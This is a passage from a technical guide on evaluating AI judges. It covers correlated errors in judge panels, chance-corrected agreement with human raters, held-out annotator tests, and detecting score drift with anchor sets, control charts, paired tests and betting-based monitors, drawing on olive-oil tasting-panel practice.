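Using different models should help if they make different mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels on the same 400 pairs from RewardBench.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
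|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Six frontier and five open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Adding five much weaker judges to the six frontier models doubled the effective votes and slightly raised the majority's accuracy, but the three strongest judges by themselves were still more accurate. On 300 pairs from a second dataset, which covered safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0% for those three. Effective votes measure how independent the judges' errors are, not how accurate the judges are, since a panel of coin-flippers would have perfectly independent errors.

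Mistakes in the reference answers can make accurate judges' errors look more correlated than they are. If a few labels were wrong, two perfect judges would appear to share every error. Similarly, with numerical scores, if two judges' errors are independent and have the same variance as the error in a human panel's average, their errors measured against that average would have a correlation of 0.5, because both include the human error. A developer therefore needs a precise human average before concluding that judges share errors.

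Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee different errors. In Kohli's MNLI test, the average error correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Having the judges reason step by step raised the average correlation for the whole panel from 0.39 to 0.46. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judge model.

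It's better to choose judges by measuring their errors. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members of each. The new panels were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate, and a measure of error diversity rose by 25% to 56%. The replacements were less accurate individually than the judges they replaced, which had been duplicating one another. This method requires items that people have already labelled, and Kohli's estimates stabilized only at about 200 items. The 24 stories in the small team's test plan would be too few, because two judges with unrelated errors could easily show a correlation of 0.4 in either direction.

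Mixed panels are also useful when the items come from AI models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider. When a judge and the model it grades make the same mistake, the judge marks the mistake as correct. A team comparing stories by several companies' models would be unwise to rely on a judge from one of those companies.

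A mixed panel is therefore a reasonable choice for a team that doesn't yet know which judge is best. Once the team has enough human scores to find out, a single judge may do as well. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), the majority vote of three models agreed with the human consensus about as well as the best single model did.

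The analysis of any panel should treat each item, not each vote, as one observation. Hossain and colleagues had ten judges (five models with two prompts each) compare two groups of responses on 100 pairs. Treating the 1,000 votes as independent made the difference statistically significant, but treating each pair as one observation did not. The two methods disagreed in this way in up to 28% of the comparisons.

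Agreement between AI judges also cannot replace a comparison with people. *LitReview Arena* (2026) had AI judges and experts compare AI-written literature reviews. Two AI judges agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every quality, including those on which they matched the experts poorly. *SAGE* (2026), a system for evaluating literature, reports "inter-rater agreement" above 94%, but a single model, GPT-5-mini, did all the rating, so the figure is closer to what sensory scientists call repeatability.

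### Correcting agreement for chance

The simplest way to compare a judge with a person is to count how often they give the same verdict. This can be misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose an editor and an AI judge each decide whether to accept 100 stories:

| | Editor accepts | Editor rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 75 | 8 | 83 |
| Judge rejects | 7 | 10 | 17 |
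| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

They agree on 85 stories. But if the judge had accepted a random 83 stories, both would still have accepted about 0.83 × 0.82 = 68% of them and both rejected about 0.17 × 0.18 = 3%. Chance alone would give 71% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the judge covers:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

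With observed agreement of 85% and chance agreement of 71%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.71)/(1 − 0.71), or about 0.48. The low figure makes sense because the judge accepted 8 of the 18 stories that the editor rejected. If the judge and the editor had each accepted half the stories, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same observed agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

Norman and colleagues found a similar gap for all 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations for which experts had compared the responses. Raw agreement ranged from 79% to 85%, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had 84.8% agreement and a kappa of 0.49.

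Correcting for chance doesn't explain the whole gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues calculated raw agreement without the pairs that people had called a tie, but kappa appears to include them. MT-Bench's three verdicts (A, B and tie) are about equally common, so a kappa of 0.49 would mean agreement on roughly 66% of all the pairs. Many of the extra disagreements probably involve ties. On RewardBench, which has no ties, Claude's 94.3% agreement gave a kappa of 0.88, almost exactly what the correction for chance predicts. A fair comparison of kappa with raw agreement would use the same items for both.

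Unweighted kappa suits verdicts better than scores, because it treats a 7 and an 8 as no closer than a 2 and an 8. For scores, Krippendorff's alpha can account for how far apart the scores are.

### Comparing a judge with a held-out person

A kappa of 0.6 may be poor or excellent, depending on how well people agree. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compares the best judge on each of two benchmarks with human annotators. On one, the judge's kappa was 0.753 and the human kappa was 0.920. On the other, the judge's kappa was lower, at 0.620, but exceeded the human kappa of 0.562.

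Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this comparison into a test. It removes one person from the panel, then checks whether the judge or that person comes closer to everyone else. Suppose three readers score a story's vividness at 6, 7 and 4, and the judge gives it a 6. With the third reader held out, the others' scores are 6 and 7. The distance from them is

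judge: √((0² + 1²)/2) = 0.71

third reader: √((2² + 3²)/2) = 2.55,

so the judge wins. With the second reader held out, the judge wins again, by 1.41 to 2.24. With the first held out, the two tie, because both gave a 6. Unlike a correlation, these distances also penalise a judge that is too severe.

The test repeats this for 50 to 100 items and calculates how often the judge does at least as well as each person. Because people cost more, it allows the judge to do slightly worse. The judge passes if it meets this standard, with statistical significance, against at least half the people.

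*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a version for items scored by different people. It draws three human scores for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. By default, disagreement (1 − alpha) may rise by at most 10%. If the human alpha is .60, the mixed panel's must be at least .56, with an allowance for chance.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Judges passed in 35% of the combinations with a standard prompt, and in 47% with each judge's best prompt. On one dataset of photographs with known correct labels, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

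Passing the test means little when people hardly agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once the human alpha fell below about .1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least .2. The tasters in *TASTEBENCH* had an alpha of .077, which is below that minimum.

An AI judge can also agree with people more often than people agree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), an AI judge matched individual experts' choices between research reports 68% of the time, while two experts matched each other 58% of the time. A judge can do this simply by siding with the majority. If 70% of experts prefer one report in each pair, a judge that always picks that report will match an expert's choice 70% of the time, but two random experts will match each other only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. The study covered only ten pairs,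 so the judge's agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

### Which people?

An AI judge's agreement with people depends heavily on who the people are. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had each scored on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. Scores from one AI judge, Qwen2.5-32B, correlated at .43 to .61 with the experts' averages but only .03 to .07 with the crowdworkers'.

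Each crowdworker's scores had a correlation of about .62 with the average of the other four, so they weren't scoring at random. But their scores depended mainly on which article a summary described, and hardly at all on which system wrote it. The experts' scores predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge's did. Both the experts and the crowdworkers were reliable by the usual measures, so a reliability check would not have shown that they were measuring different things.

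The experts' scores also show how a human benchmark can lose its independence. Held-out experts had an average correlation of .76 with the rest of their panel, well above the judge's .55. However, the experts had scored in two rounds and could see one another's first-round scores during the second. Krippendorff's alpha rose from .41 to .71 between the rounds. Discussion may have corrected mistakes, but some experts may have deferred to the others. A developer who wants a fair benchmark should keep the scores people gave before seeing anyone else's.

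### Stories, jokes and images

Experts often disagree about creative work. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects results from earlier studies. On 48 stories, experts' kappas were .39 for plot structure and pacing, and .27 for coherence. Three comedians rating the originality of 240 jokes reached only .19. But *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* cites a 2004 study that found "an extremely high level" of agreement on the creativity of teenagers' essays, poems and stories.

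AI judges of fiction have had mixed results. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash and three people rated 200 stories on qualities such as completeness and logic. Gemini's ratings had an average rank correlation of .44 with the median of the three people's ratings. Each person's correlation with the median of the other two averaged .40, and the researchers call Gemini comparable to a person.

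The two figures are not directly comparable, because the judge is compared with the median of three people and each reader with the median of two, which is less reliable. If the readers' errors are independent and medians behave roughly like averages, adding the third reader would raise a correlation from .40 to about .44. That would account for the judge's whole lead, though the judge would still be about as good as one reader. Comparing the judge with the same two people as each reader would have been fairer.

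Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, found much weaker agreement. A group of 115 experts, students and other readers rated 100 stories by people and 100 by AI models on 11 qualities. Llama 3.3 70B scored each quality in a separate call. The study measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two scorers put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, adjusted for ties. On the human-written stories, tau was .31 for elaboration (richness of detail), .23 for overall creativity and .01 for surprise. Ignoring ties, a tau of .31 means that two scorers put a pair in the same order about 65% of the time, and .01 is no better than guessing.

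The judge also gave every AI-written story a perfect 5 for creativity, while people gave these stories an average of 3.27 and the human-written ones 3.16. Neither the judge nor the readers knew who had written each story. The human scores partly explain the low correlations, since each story had only about two ratings and most readers were native Italian speakers who could read the stories in translation. But having only two ratings per story can't explain the judge's perfect scores. Llama 3.3 is an old model, so newer judges may do better.

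*Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues, 2026) compared attractiveness ratings of 102 faces in images from Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok with ratings from 2,513 people. The models ranked the faces much as people did, but their scores were higher and closer together than people's. All the models except Grok agreed strongly with one another. The researchers work for a company that sells beauty advice.

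*How LLMs See Creativity* (2026) found similar leniency when models rated the creativity of AI-generated images. The models also rated hand-drawn sketches, and some of their agreement with people came from the density of lines in the drawing. After the researchers controlled for this, the correlations ranged from .17 to .56, and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest.

Preferences between AI-generated images are harder to use as a benchmark. People's alpha was .12 in two of Omar and colleagues' image datasets, .04 for videos, and .05 or less in two datasets of synthetic speech, their task closest to music. All these figures are below the minimum Omar and colleagues recommend for their test.

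## Detecting drift over time

An AI judge can score consistently within a week and still score the same stories half a point lower months later. In human panels this is called panel drift, and ISO says it happens when the panel's sensitivity changes or the panel becomes prone to a bias. The 2021 standard covers repeating the tests of discrimination, agreement and repeatability over time, but it gives no methods for measuring drift.

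Those tests can't detect a shift that every assessor shares. Suppose a panel's average hardness scores for three cookies are 3, 5 and 7 in March and 4, 6 and 8 in September. The panel may distinguish the cookies, agree and repeat its scores equally well on both dates. Detecting the shift requires comparing the two sets of scores, using September cookies that are as hard as the March ones were.

### Control samples and anchor sets

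Olive oil laboratories check their tasters with two kinds of hidden sample, under the International Olive Council's *Internal quality control guidelines for sensory analysis laboratories* (2026). One is a blind duplicate, where the panel leader serves the same oil twice under different codes, at random positions in the session. Duplicates should make up at least 9% of the samples, or one for every 11 oils, with preferably one on every tasting day. After a long break, such as a holiday, the panel does its checks before scoring real samples.

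Duplicates measure only random error. If all the tasters have become harsher, they will score both duplicates more harshly. At least once a month, the panel also tastes an oil whose score is already known. This can be a certified reference material or an oil left over from a proficiency test, in which many laboratories score the same samples. If neither is available, the laboratory prepares its own reference oil and has at least three accredited panels characterise it. Over a year, these oils should cover different grades and intensities.

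Known oils are hard to keep because each tasting uses a large quantity and the flavour changes in storage. The International Olive Council suggests refrigerating control samples in 150 ml bottles for up to a year.

For an AI judge, the counterpart is an anchor set of fixed stories with frozen human scores. The judge rescores these stories at intervals. The stories don't spoil or run out, but the olive panels' rule of treating a control sample exactly like any other still applies. The anchors should go through the same program, prompt and settings as the real stories. Otherwise, someone could edit the live prompt while the anchor check kept using the old one.

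Response caching has to be off as well, or the anchor scores could look perfectly stable even if the provider had replaced the model.

### The olive panels' indices

The guidelines use two numbers to track each taster. The precision number (PN) compares the taster's two scores for each duplicated oil, and the deviation number (DN) compares one of those scores with the panel's median from the same tasting:

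PN = Σ(first score − second score)² / n

DN = Σ(taster's score − panel median)² / n,

where n is the number of duplicated oils, usually between 6 and 10. Both should be at most 2.0. A taster who is off by 1.4 points every time just passes, because 1.4² is 1.96. The International Olive Council works through an example with six oils:

| Oil | First score | Second score | Panel median, second tasting |
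|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The squared differences between the first and second scores add up to 1.31, so PN is 0.22. The squared differences between the second scores and the medians add up to 1.00, so DN is 0.17. Both values are far below the limit.

Yet all six of the second scores are below the panel's median, by an average of 0.37 points. A taster with no tendency to score high or low would have only about a 3% chance of being on the same side of the median all six times. DN doesn't show this pattern because squaring removes the sign, so the guidelines recommend a chart to show the direction.

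If each item has two replicates, PN is twice the mean square error from the one-way analysis of variance, so a PN of 2.0 corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.0 between repeated scores. A team can calculate PN for an AI judge from duplicates alone, but the limit of 2.0 was chosen for olive tasters on a 10 cm scale and has no special meaning for stories.

Older papers use different names and limits. The International Olive Council's *Guidelines for the accreditation of sensory testing laboratories* (2017) had a repeatability index and a deviation index, both with a limit of 3.0. For one duplicated oil, the repeatability index was

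1 + (first score − second score)² / 2,

so two scores could differ by up to 2 points. Over six duplicates, the old limit allowed an average squared difference of 4, and the present one allows 2. The deviation index was 1 plus the average squared distance from the panel median, so a limit of 3.0 on the old index is the same as 2.0 on DN.

Comparing a taster with the panel's median can't reveal drift in the panel as a whole, because the median moves with the tasters. To detect that drift, the laboratory compares the panel's median with the known value of a reference oil in the same way.

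### Control charts

A control chart plots the result of each check in order of date, with limits that show how much variation to expect. For reference oils, the chart shows

z = (score − reference value) / standard deviation.

The standard deviation can be 0.7, the International Olive Council's figure for the tasting method. Warning limits are at ±2 and action limits at ±3. These results each count as out of control:

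- one point beyond an action limit
- two points in a row between a warning limit and an action limit
- ten points in a row on the same side of zero, even if all of them are within the warning limits.

Seven points in a row on the same side of zero count as a sign of a trend. If the scores are normally distributed around the right value, a single point crosses an action limit about 0.3% of the time. A given run of seven points stays between zero and the same warning limit about 1% of the time, and a run of ten about 0.1%. Run rules help detect small, lasting shifts that would rarely cross a limit, but they are slow with one reference oil a month, because a run of ten points takes ten months.

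The same scores can be used to compare laboratories. In *Alignment and Proficiency of Virgin Olive Oil Sensory Panels*, one panel calculated them for six panels after each group of oils to monitor how close each panel was to the right values.

A chart for an AI judge could plot its average score for a fixed set of anchors. Suppose the judge's repeated scores for a story have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the team knows the long-run average for each of 20 anchors. If the judge scores each anchor once, the average of the 20 scores will have a standard deviation of 0.5/√20, or 0.11. The action limits are 0.34 points above and below the long-run average.

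If the judge became half a point harsher, the next check would cross the limit about 93% of the time. A shift of 0.2 points would cross it on only about one check in nine, so the team would usually need several checks or a run of points on one side to notice it. Each check takes only 20 calls, so the team can run them daily instead of monthly.

### Gradual drift and sudden steps

A human panel's scores change when its members change how they score. López-López and colleagues found no overall shift between their olive panel's three sessions on any of the 33 attributes. But on 18 of them, some panelists' scores changed differently from the others' between sessions. One panelist scored the redness of the flesh very high in the first session and low in the second. With 14 people on the panel, such changes can largely cancel out in the average.

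An AI judge's scores should vary around the same average as long as the model, prompt and settings don't change. When a provider replaces the model or someone edits the prompt, the average can jump at once. Such a jump affects every later score, and there are no other panel members to offset it.

A team that plans to edit its prompt or move to a new model can first score the anchors with both the old and new setups and see any shift before it affects real stories. Scheduled checks are for unannounced changes. Recording the model version and prompt with every score makes it easier to find the cause of a shift later.

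The average score for ordinary stories is a poor substitute for anchors. It may fall because the judge has become harsher, the stories have become worse, or more of them now come from a genre that the judge scores low.

### Five version changes

Sunkavalli's 12 essay judges included five pairs of older and newer models. Both models in a pair scored the same Brazilian essays, so any difference comes from the judge. Every pair differed in severity:

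| Change of model | Shift in average score, out of 1,000 | Weighted kappa with human scores | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | .32 to .36 | .51 to .51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | .36 to .25 | .51 to .53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | .36 to .35 | .55 to .56 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | .18 to .33 | .47 to .50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | .38 to .38 | .50 to .53 |

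To test whether chance could explain the shifts, Sunkavalli randomly reversed the sign of the difference between the two versions on each essay, and repeated this many times. If the versions were equally severe, the real shifts would resemble these random ones. All five real shifts exceeded the 99% limit, which was adjusted for testing several pairs.

The shifts have no consistent direction, so a team couldn't plan for them. Sonnet became more lenient in one shift and much harsher in the next. The smallest change, 19 points, would rarely matter to a student, but a change of 133 points equals two-thirds of a scoring step on each of the exam's five criteria.

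Weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa in which the penalty for a disagreement grows with the square of its size, is sensitive to severity. It rose in two of the five pairs and fell in two. For the fifth pair, the Llama models, the estimate was too uncertain to show whether it had changed. Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli had predicted "silent drift", in which severity would shift while agreement stayed the same, but the results refuted this.

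Correlation would have given almost no warning. When Sonnet's scores fell by 133 points, their correlation with the human scores rose slightly, so a team tracking only correlation might have mistaken the new version for an improvement.

A school that scored its students' writing with Sonnet 4.5 one year and Sonnet 4.6 the next would have reported a fall of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, even if the writing hadn't changed. Scores from the two versions need to be put on one scale (re-equated) before anyone compares them.

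These five comparisons were between models with different names, so they show how much an upgrade can matter, not how often providers change a model without saying so. Sunkavalli also accessed all the models through Amazon Bedrock, so a shift could have come partly from how that service ran a model.

### Checking that the model is still the same

Some of the model names in Sunkavalli's study were aliases, which a provider can point to a different version. To detect such a switch, Sunkavalli set aside 12 essays as "identity canaries" and had every judge score them at temperature 0 in three rounds: at the start of data collection, at the change of day and at the end. A change in a judge's pattern of scores would have halted the study and voided that judge's data.

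The canaries revealed a different problem, the loss of access to a model. Between the Portuguese and English parts of the study, Claude Sonnet 4's provider classed it as a legacy model and closed it to accounts like Sunkavalli's. All 12 canary requests failed in the next round. A refused request is easy to notice, so this failure doesn't show how well rescoring 12 essays would detect a change in scoring that produces no error. The study has Portuguese results for Sonnet 4 but no English ones. The model had completed only one round of canaries, so Sunkavalli had no earlier round to compare it with.

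Canaries need no human scores, because they compare a judge's answers with its own earlier ones. Running them at temperature 0 removes most of the random variation, which makes a real change easier to see. Scores at temperature 0 also seem to be a fair guide to a judge's severity at other settings. For the 11 judges still available, average scores at temperatures of 0 and 0.7 differed by at most 9 points out of 1,000.

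The loss of Sonnet 4 is a reason to store several of a model's scores for every anchor while the model is still available, because nobody can find out afterwards how it would have scored them.

### How many anchors a paired test needs

Once a team has scores for the same anchors from before and after a possible change, it can subtract one from the other for each story and test whether the average difference is zero. This is a paired t-test:

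t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √m),

where m is the number of anchors. Pairing removes the differences in quality between stories, which would otherwise hide a small shift.

The number of anchors depends on the smallest shift worth detecting. In Sunkavalli's five pairs, the standard deviation of the differences was between 47 and 104 points. Take 47 and a true shift of 19 points, as with Claude Opus:

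- With 20 anchors, the average difference has a standard error of 47/√20 = 10.5 points. The shift is 1.8 standard errors, but the 5% test requires about 2.1. Its power, or chance of detecting the shift, is about 0.4.
- With 100 anchors, the standard error is 4.7 points. The shift is 4.0 standard errors, and the test requires about 2.0. Its power is 0.98.

Sunkavalli estimated power by repeatedly drawing anchors from the real scores. With 100 anchors, the power to detect the Opus shift was .99, close to the calculated value. With 20 anchors, power was at least .86 for each of the other four shifts. The test gave a false alarm 4% to 6% of the time, about as intended.

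For a power of 80%, a rough formula is

m = 7.85 × (standard deviation / shift)²,

plus about two for small samples. The 19-point shift needs about 50 anchors. Halving the shift quadruples the number. If the standard deviation were 104 instead of 47, the same shift would need nearly 240.

Sunkavalli averaged three calls per essay under each version, so a team that makes one call per story will have noisier differences and need more anchors. The standard deviation isn't known until after a change, so it is safer to plan with a cautious value, such as one from an earlier pair of models, than to assume the smallest.

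The alternative is to track agreement with the human scores. For the large Sonnet shift, weighted kappa had a power of .77 with 20 anchors and .93 with 50. The paired test did better than kappa with fewer anchors and also gave the size and direction of the shift.

### Why repeated testing needs a different threshold

Repeating a test over time makes a false alarm more likely, just as testing many attributes does. If a team runs a 5% test on fresh data every week for a year and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Control charts reduce the problem by placing the action limit at three standard deviations, where false alarms are much rarer, but a chart with a thousand independent points would still have a 93% chance of at least one.

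Dividing the 5% by the number of tests solves the problem if the team knows that number in advance, but the team can't know it when the monitor runs for as long as the judge is in use.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested a rolling z-test, which Li describes as the usual practice in industry, on simulated streams of 1,200 items made from real AI scores. The judge scored one anchor after every fifth item, and each time the test compared the latest anchor scores with the starting level, at the 5% significance level. It raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing changed, and on 67% in a second dataset.

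### Betting against the judge

Li's alternative treats each anchor score as the outcome of a bet. All scores run from 0 to 1. For each anchor that the judge scores again, the monitor calculates a rescaled gap from the frozen human score:

g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2.

A judge that exactly matches the human score has a gap of 0.5. Let q be the original judge's average gap over the whole anchor set. A judge may start out harsher than people, so the monitor checks only for changes from q.

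An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the judge has become harsher. After each anchor, the wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ(q − g),

where λ is the size of the bet. A second gambler bets that the judge has become more lenient, with g − q in place of q − g. Each quality that the judge scores has its own pair of gamblers. The size of each bet can depend on earlier anchors but not on the current one, and it is capped so that wealth can never fall below zero.

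Suppose q is 0.5 and λ stays at 1. An anchor that the judge scores 0.2 below the human score has a gap of 0.4 and multiplies the first gambler's wealth by 1.1. An anchor that the judge scores 0.2 above the human score multiplies it by 0.9. If the judge hasn't changed and both results are equally common, the wealth slowly shrinks, because one of each multiplies it by 0.99. If the judge has become harsher and scores every anchor 0.2 too low, the wealth passes 100 after 49 anchors.

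The threshold for an alarm is 2R/α, where R is the number of qualities and α is the highest acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm. With five qualities and an α of 0.1, the threshold is 100. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair and each multiplier averages 1, so a gambler's expected wealth stays at 1 however long the betting continues. The chance that a gambler ever reaches 100 is therefore at most 1%, because if it were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching 100 would have an expected wealth above 1. With two gamblers for each quality, the chance that any of the ten ever raises a false alarm is at most 10%.

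The team can therefore check the result after every anchor, for as long as it likes, and the risk will stay at or below α. The scores don't need to follow a bell curve.

The guarantee depends on q being correct. Li stored the original judge's scores and reused them, so q was exact. A live judge's scores vary between calls, so q must be estimated, and a small error in it would look like a small permanent change in the judge. Scoring every anchor several times before monitoring starts reduces that error.

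### Has the product changed, or the judge?

Li designed the method for companies that use an AI judge to monitor the quality of an AI product. If the scores fall, either the product has gotten worse or the judge has become harsher. A company that guesses wrong might withdraw a good product or ignore a real decline.

A second monitor, also based on betting, watches for falls in the product's scores. A cheap model scores every item, and the main judge scores a sample of them. A worse product can set off this monitor but can't affect the anchors, because their text and human scores are fixed. A harsher judge can set off both. The rule for combining the alarms uses a guard window of W items:

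| Alarms | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Neither monitor | No change |
| Anchors only, or anchors no later than W items after the product | The judge changed |
| Product only, or anchors more than W items after the product | The product changed |

Suppose W is 300 and the product alarm comes at item 700. If the anchor alarm comes by item 1,000, the verdict is that the judge changed. Otherwise, the verdict is that the product changed. The window is needed because a harsher judge sometimes sets off the product alarm first. A wider window allows more time for the anchor alarm but delays any verdict that the product changed.

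When both the judge and the product have changed, the rule attributes the drift to the judge. Li chose this because a product alarm is unreliable once the judge has changed. The company has to recalibrate the judge before it can find out whether product quality also fell.

### How well it worked

Li tested the method on two datasets, one of chatbot answers and one of summaries, with 60 runs for each condition. To imitate an unannounced update, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash after 300 items, which raised most average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one anchor check every five items, the method detected the change in 60 of 60 runs on the answers and 50 of 60 on the summaries, and it never attributed the change to the product.

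| Method | False alarms when nothing changed (answers, summaries) | Runs that detected the new model (answers, summaries) |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% |
| Page–Hinkley test | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% |
| Betting | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% |

The Page–Hinkley test, an older method, adds up deviations from the expected level over time. Li set its threshold using 60 separate streams without any change. The test kept false alarms low but missed most of the changes. The betting method's 97% on the answers is lower than the 60 out of 60 above, probably because its alarm came before the change in two runs. The z-test's alarm came before the change in 16 runs on the answers and 10 on the summaries.

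The new model was more lenient, so it couldn't have set off a monitor that checks only for falling scores. A harder test kept the same model but gave it a stricter prompt, which lowered most of its scores. The rule wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 29 of 120 runs on the answers with W at 50, and in 10 with W at 300. On the summaries, where the prompt lowered the scores more, raising W from 50 to 300 reduced these errors from 5 to none. Half of these runs also contained a real decline in the product, which the verdict is designed not to report.

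The method failed when it had too few anchors and checked them too rarely. With 50 anchors and one check every 20 items instead of every five, it detected the new Gemini model in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. In another test, Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 and used a guard window of 50. The product alarm usually came long before the sparse anchor checks had produced enough evidence, so the rule wrongly attributed the judge's change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on the answers and 58 of 60 on the summaries. With more anchors and more frequent checks, these errors fell to 0 on the answers and 5 on the summaries. An anchor monitor with too little data can therefore be worse than none, because it gives a definite but wrong diagnosis.

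Even the well-supplied version typically needed about 500 items on the answers and 555 on the summaries to detect the new Gemini model. A company that scores thousands of items a day would detect the change within hours, but a magazine that scores 20 stories a week would wait about six months. The magazine would do better to score 100 anchors at once every month, and after any known change, using a paired test with a stricter threshold to account for repeated testing. The betting method is more useful when scoring is continuous.

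### Changes that an average can miss

Both the paired test and the betting method check for a change in the average score. If a new model scores weak stories higher and strong ones lower, the two changes can cancel out, so the average stays the same even though the judge is using less of the scale.

In Li's data, replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with 3.5 Flash moved the average score for answer correctness by only 0.008 but changed 30% of the individual scores. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between calls. To distinguish drift from this variation, a team can compare the spread of the old and new scores and check whether the ranking of the anchors changes more between versions than between replicates from one version.

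Li's anchor monitor also combines all topics. If a judge changed only how it scores technical answers, the overall average would move very little. An anchor set for stories should therefore cover every main genre, with enough anchors to check each one where a change would matter.

### Anchors that age or leak

An anchor can stop being a good reference even though its text stays the same. If editors come to expect more from a vivid story, the frozen human scores will reflect the old standard. A growing gap between the judge's scores and the human scores would still be real, but the judge might not be the cause. Li recommends having people rescore the anchors periodically and setting a new baseline.

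The anchors can also stop resembling the stories the judge scores. If a magazine begins to receive stories written with AI, a set collected before then is little help in predicting how a new judge will score those stories. Replacing a few anchors at a time, and having the judge score the old and new ones together, would keep the chart continuous.

Leaked anchors are harder to notice. If the anchors and their human scores are online, a later model may have learned them in training. It could then match the human scores on the anchors while scoring everything else differently, and the monitor would show no change. A team can cause the same problem by using the anchors to write or adjust the prompt.

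Sunkavalli tested whether the models used as judges had memorised the essays, which were all public. Each model was given the first 150 words of an essay and asked to continue it. Sunkavalli measured how much of the continuation matched the real text, and compared this with results for artificial essays written after the models' training. None of the 22 combinations of model and essay collection showed signs of memorisation. The test is weak, though, because a model may have learned from an essay without being able to recite it.

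A private anchor set is better protection, though a team that uses a commercial service still has to send the text to the provider. The team can also keep a reserve set of anchors that it rarely uses. It would score both sets with the original judge at the start, and again after a suspected change. If the scores move on the reserve set but not on the regular one, the regular anchors have probably leaked.

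## Retraining, recalibrating or replacing a judge

When a test finds a fault in an AI judge, the developer can edit its rubric or examples, fine-tune it, switch to another model, or keep the judge unchanged and correct its scores with a formula. A formula can correct the scores of a judge that is always two points too harsh, but it can't help if the judge ranks the stories in the wrong order.

| Fault | Statistical sign | What a panel leader does | Counterpart for an AI judge | Tested on AI judges? |
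|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor repeatability | High mean square error between replicates | Gives more practice on repeated samples | Average several calls | Yes. It steadies the score but leaves any bias |
| Weak discrimination | Low F on items that clearly differ | Has the assessor practise ranking similar samples | Add scored examples from neighbouring levels, or switch models | Partly |
| Severity | Average score above or below the reference | Gives feedback against target scores | Add or subtract the average difference found on anchors | Yes, on essays |
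| Narrow scale use | Slope below 1 against the panel | Serves the samples that define the ends of the scale again | Stretch the scores with a formula | Yes, on essays, with little or no gain in accuracy |
| Crossover | Low or negative correlation with the panel | Redefines the attribute with new references and retrains | Rewrite the rubric, fine-tune or switch models | Yes, with mixed results |
| Halo | Residuals for different attributes rise and fall together | Trains the attributes one at a time | Score each attribute in a separate call | Yes. It halved halo on essays |
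| Order bias | Results change with an item's position | Balances the serving order | Run both orders and average them | Widely used. A constant bias cancels by arithmetic |
| Drift | Anchor scores move away from their baseline | Retrains on products with known scores | Work out a new correction from the anchors | Yes, in a simulation with real essay scores |

### Retraining and dropping assessors

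More training is usually the first remedy for human judges. An extra 60 hours of it improved Turek's smell panel. Those hours used 13 other chemicals, from acetic acid to earthy-smelling geosmin, as well as food and industrial products. Turek shows the improvement only in plots and doesn't give its size as a number.

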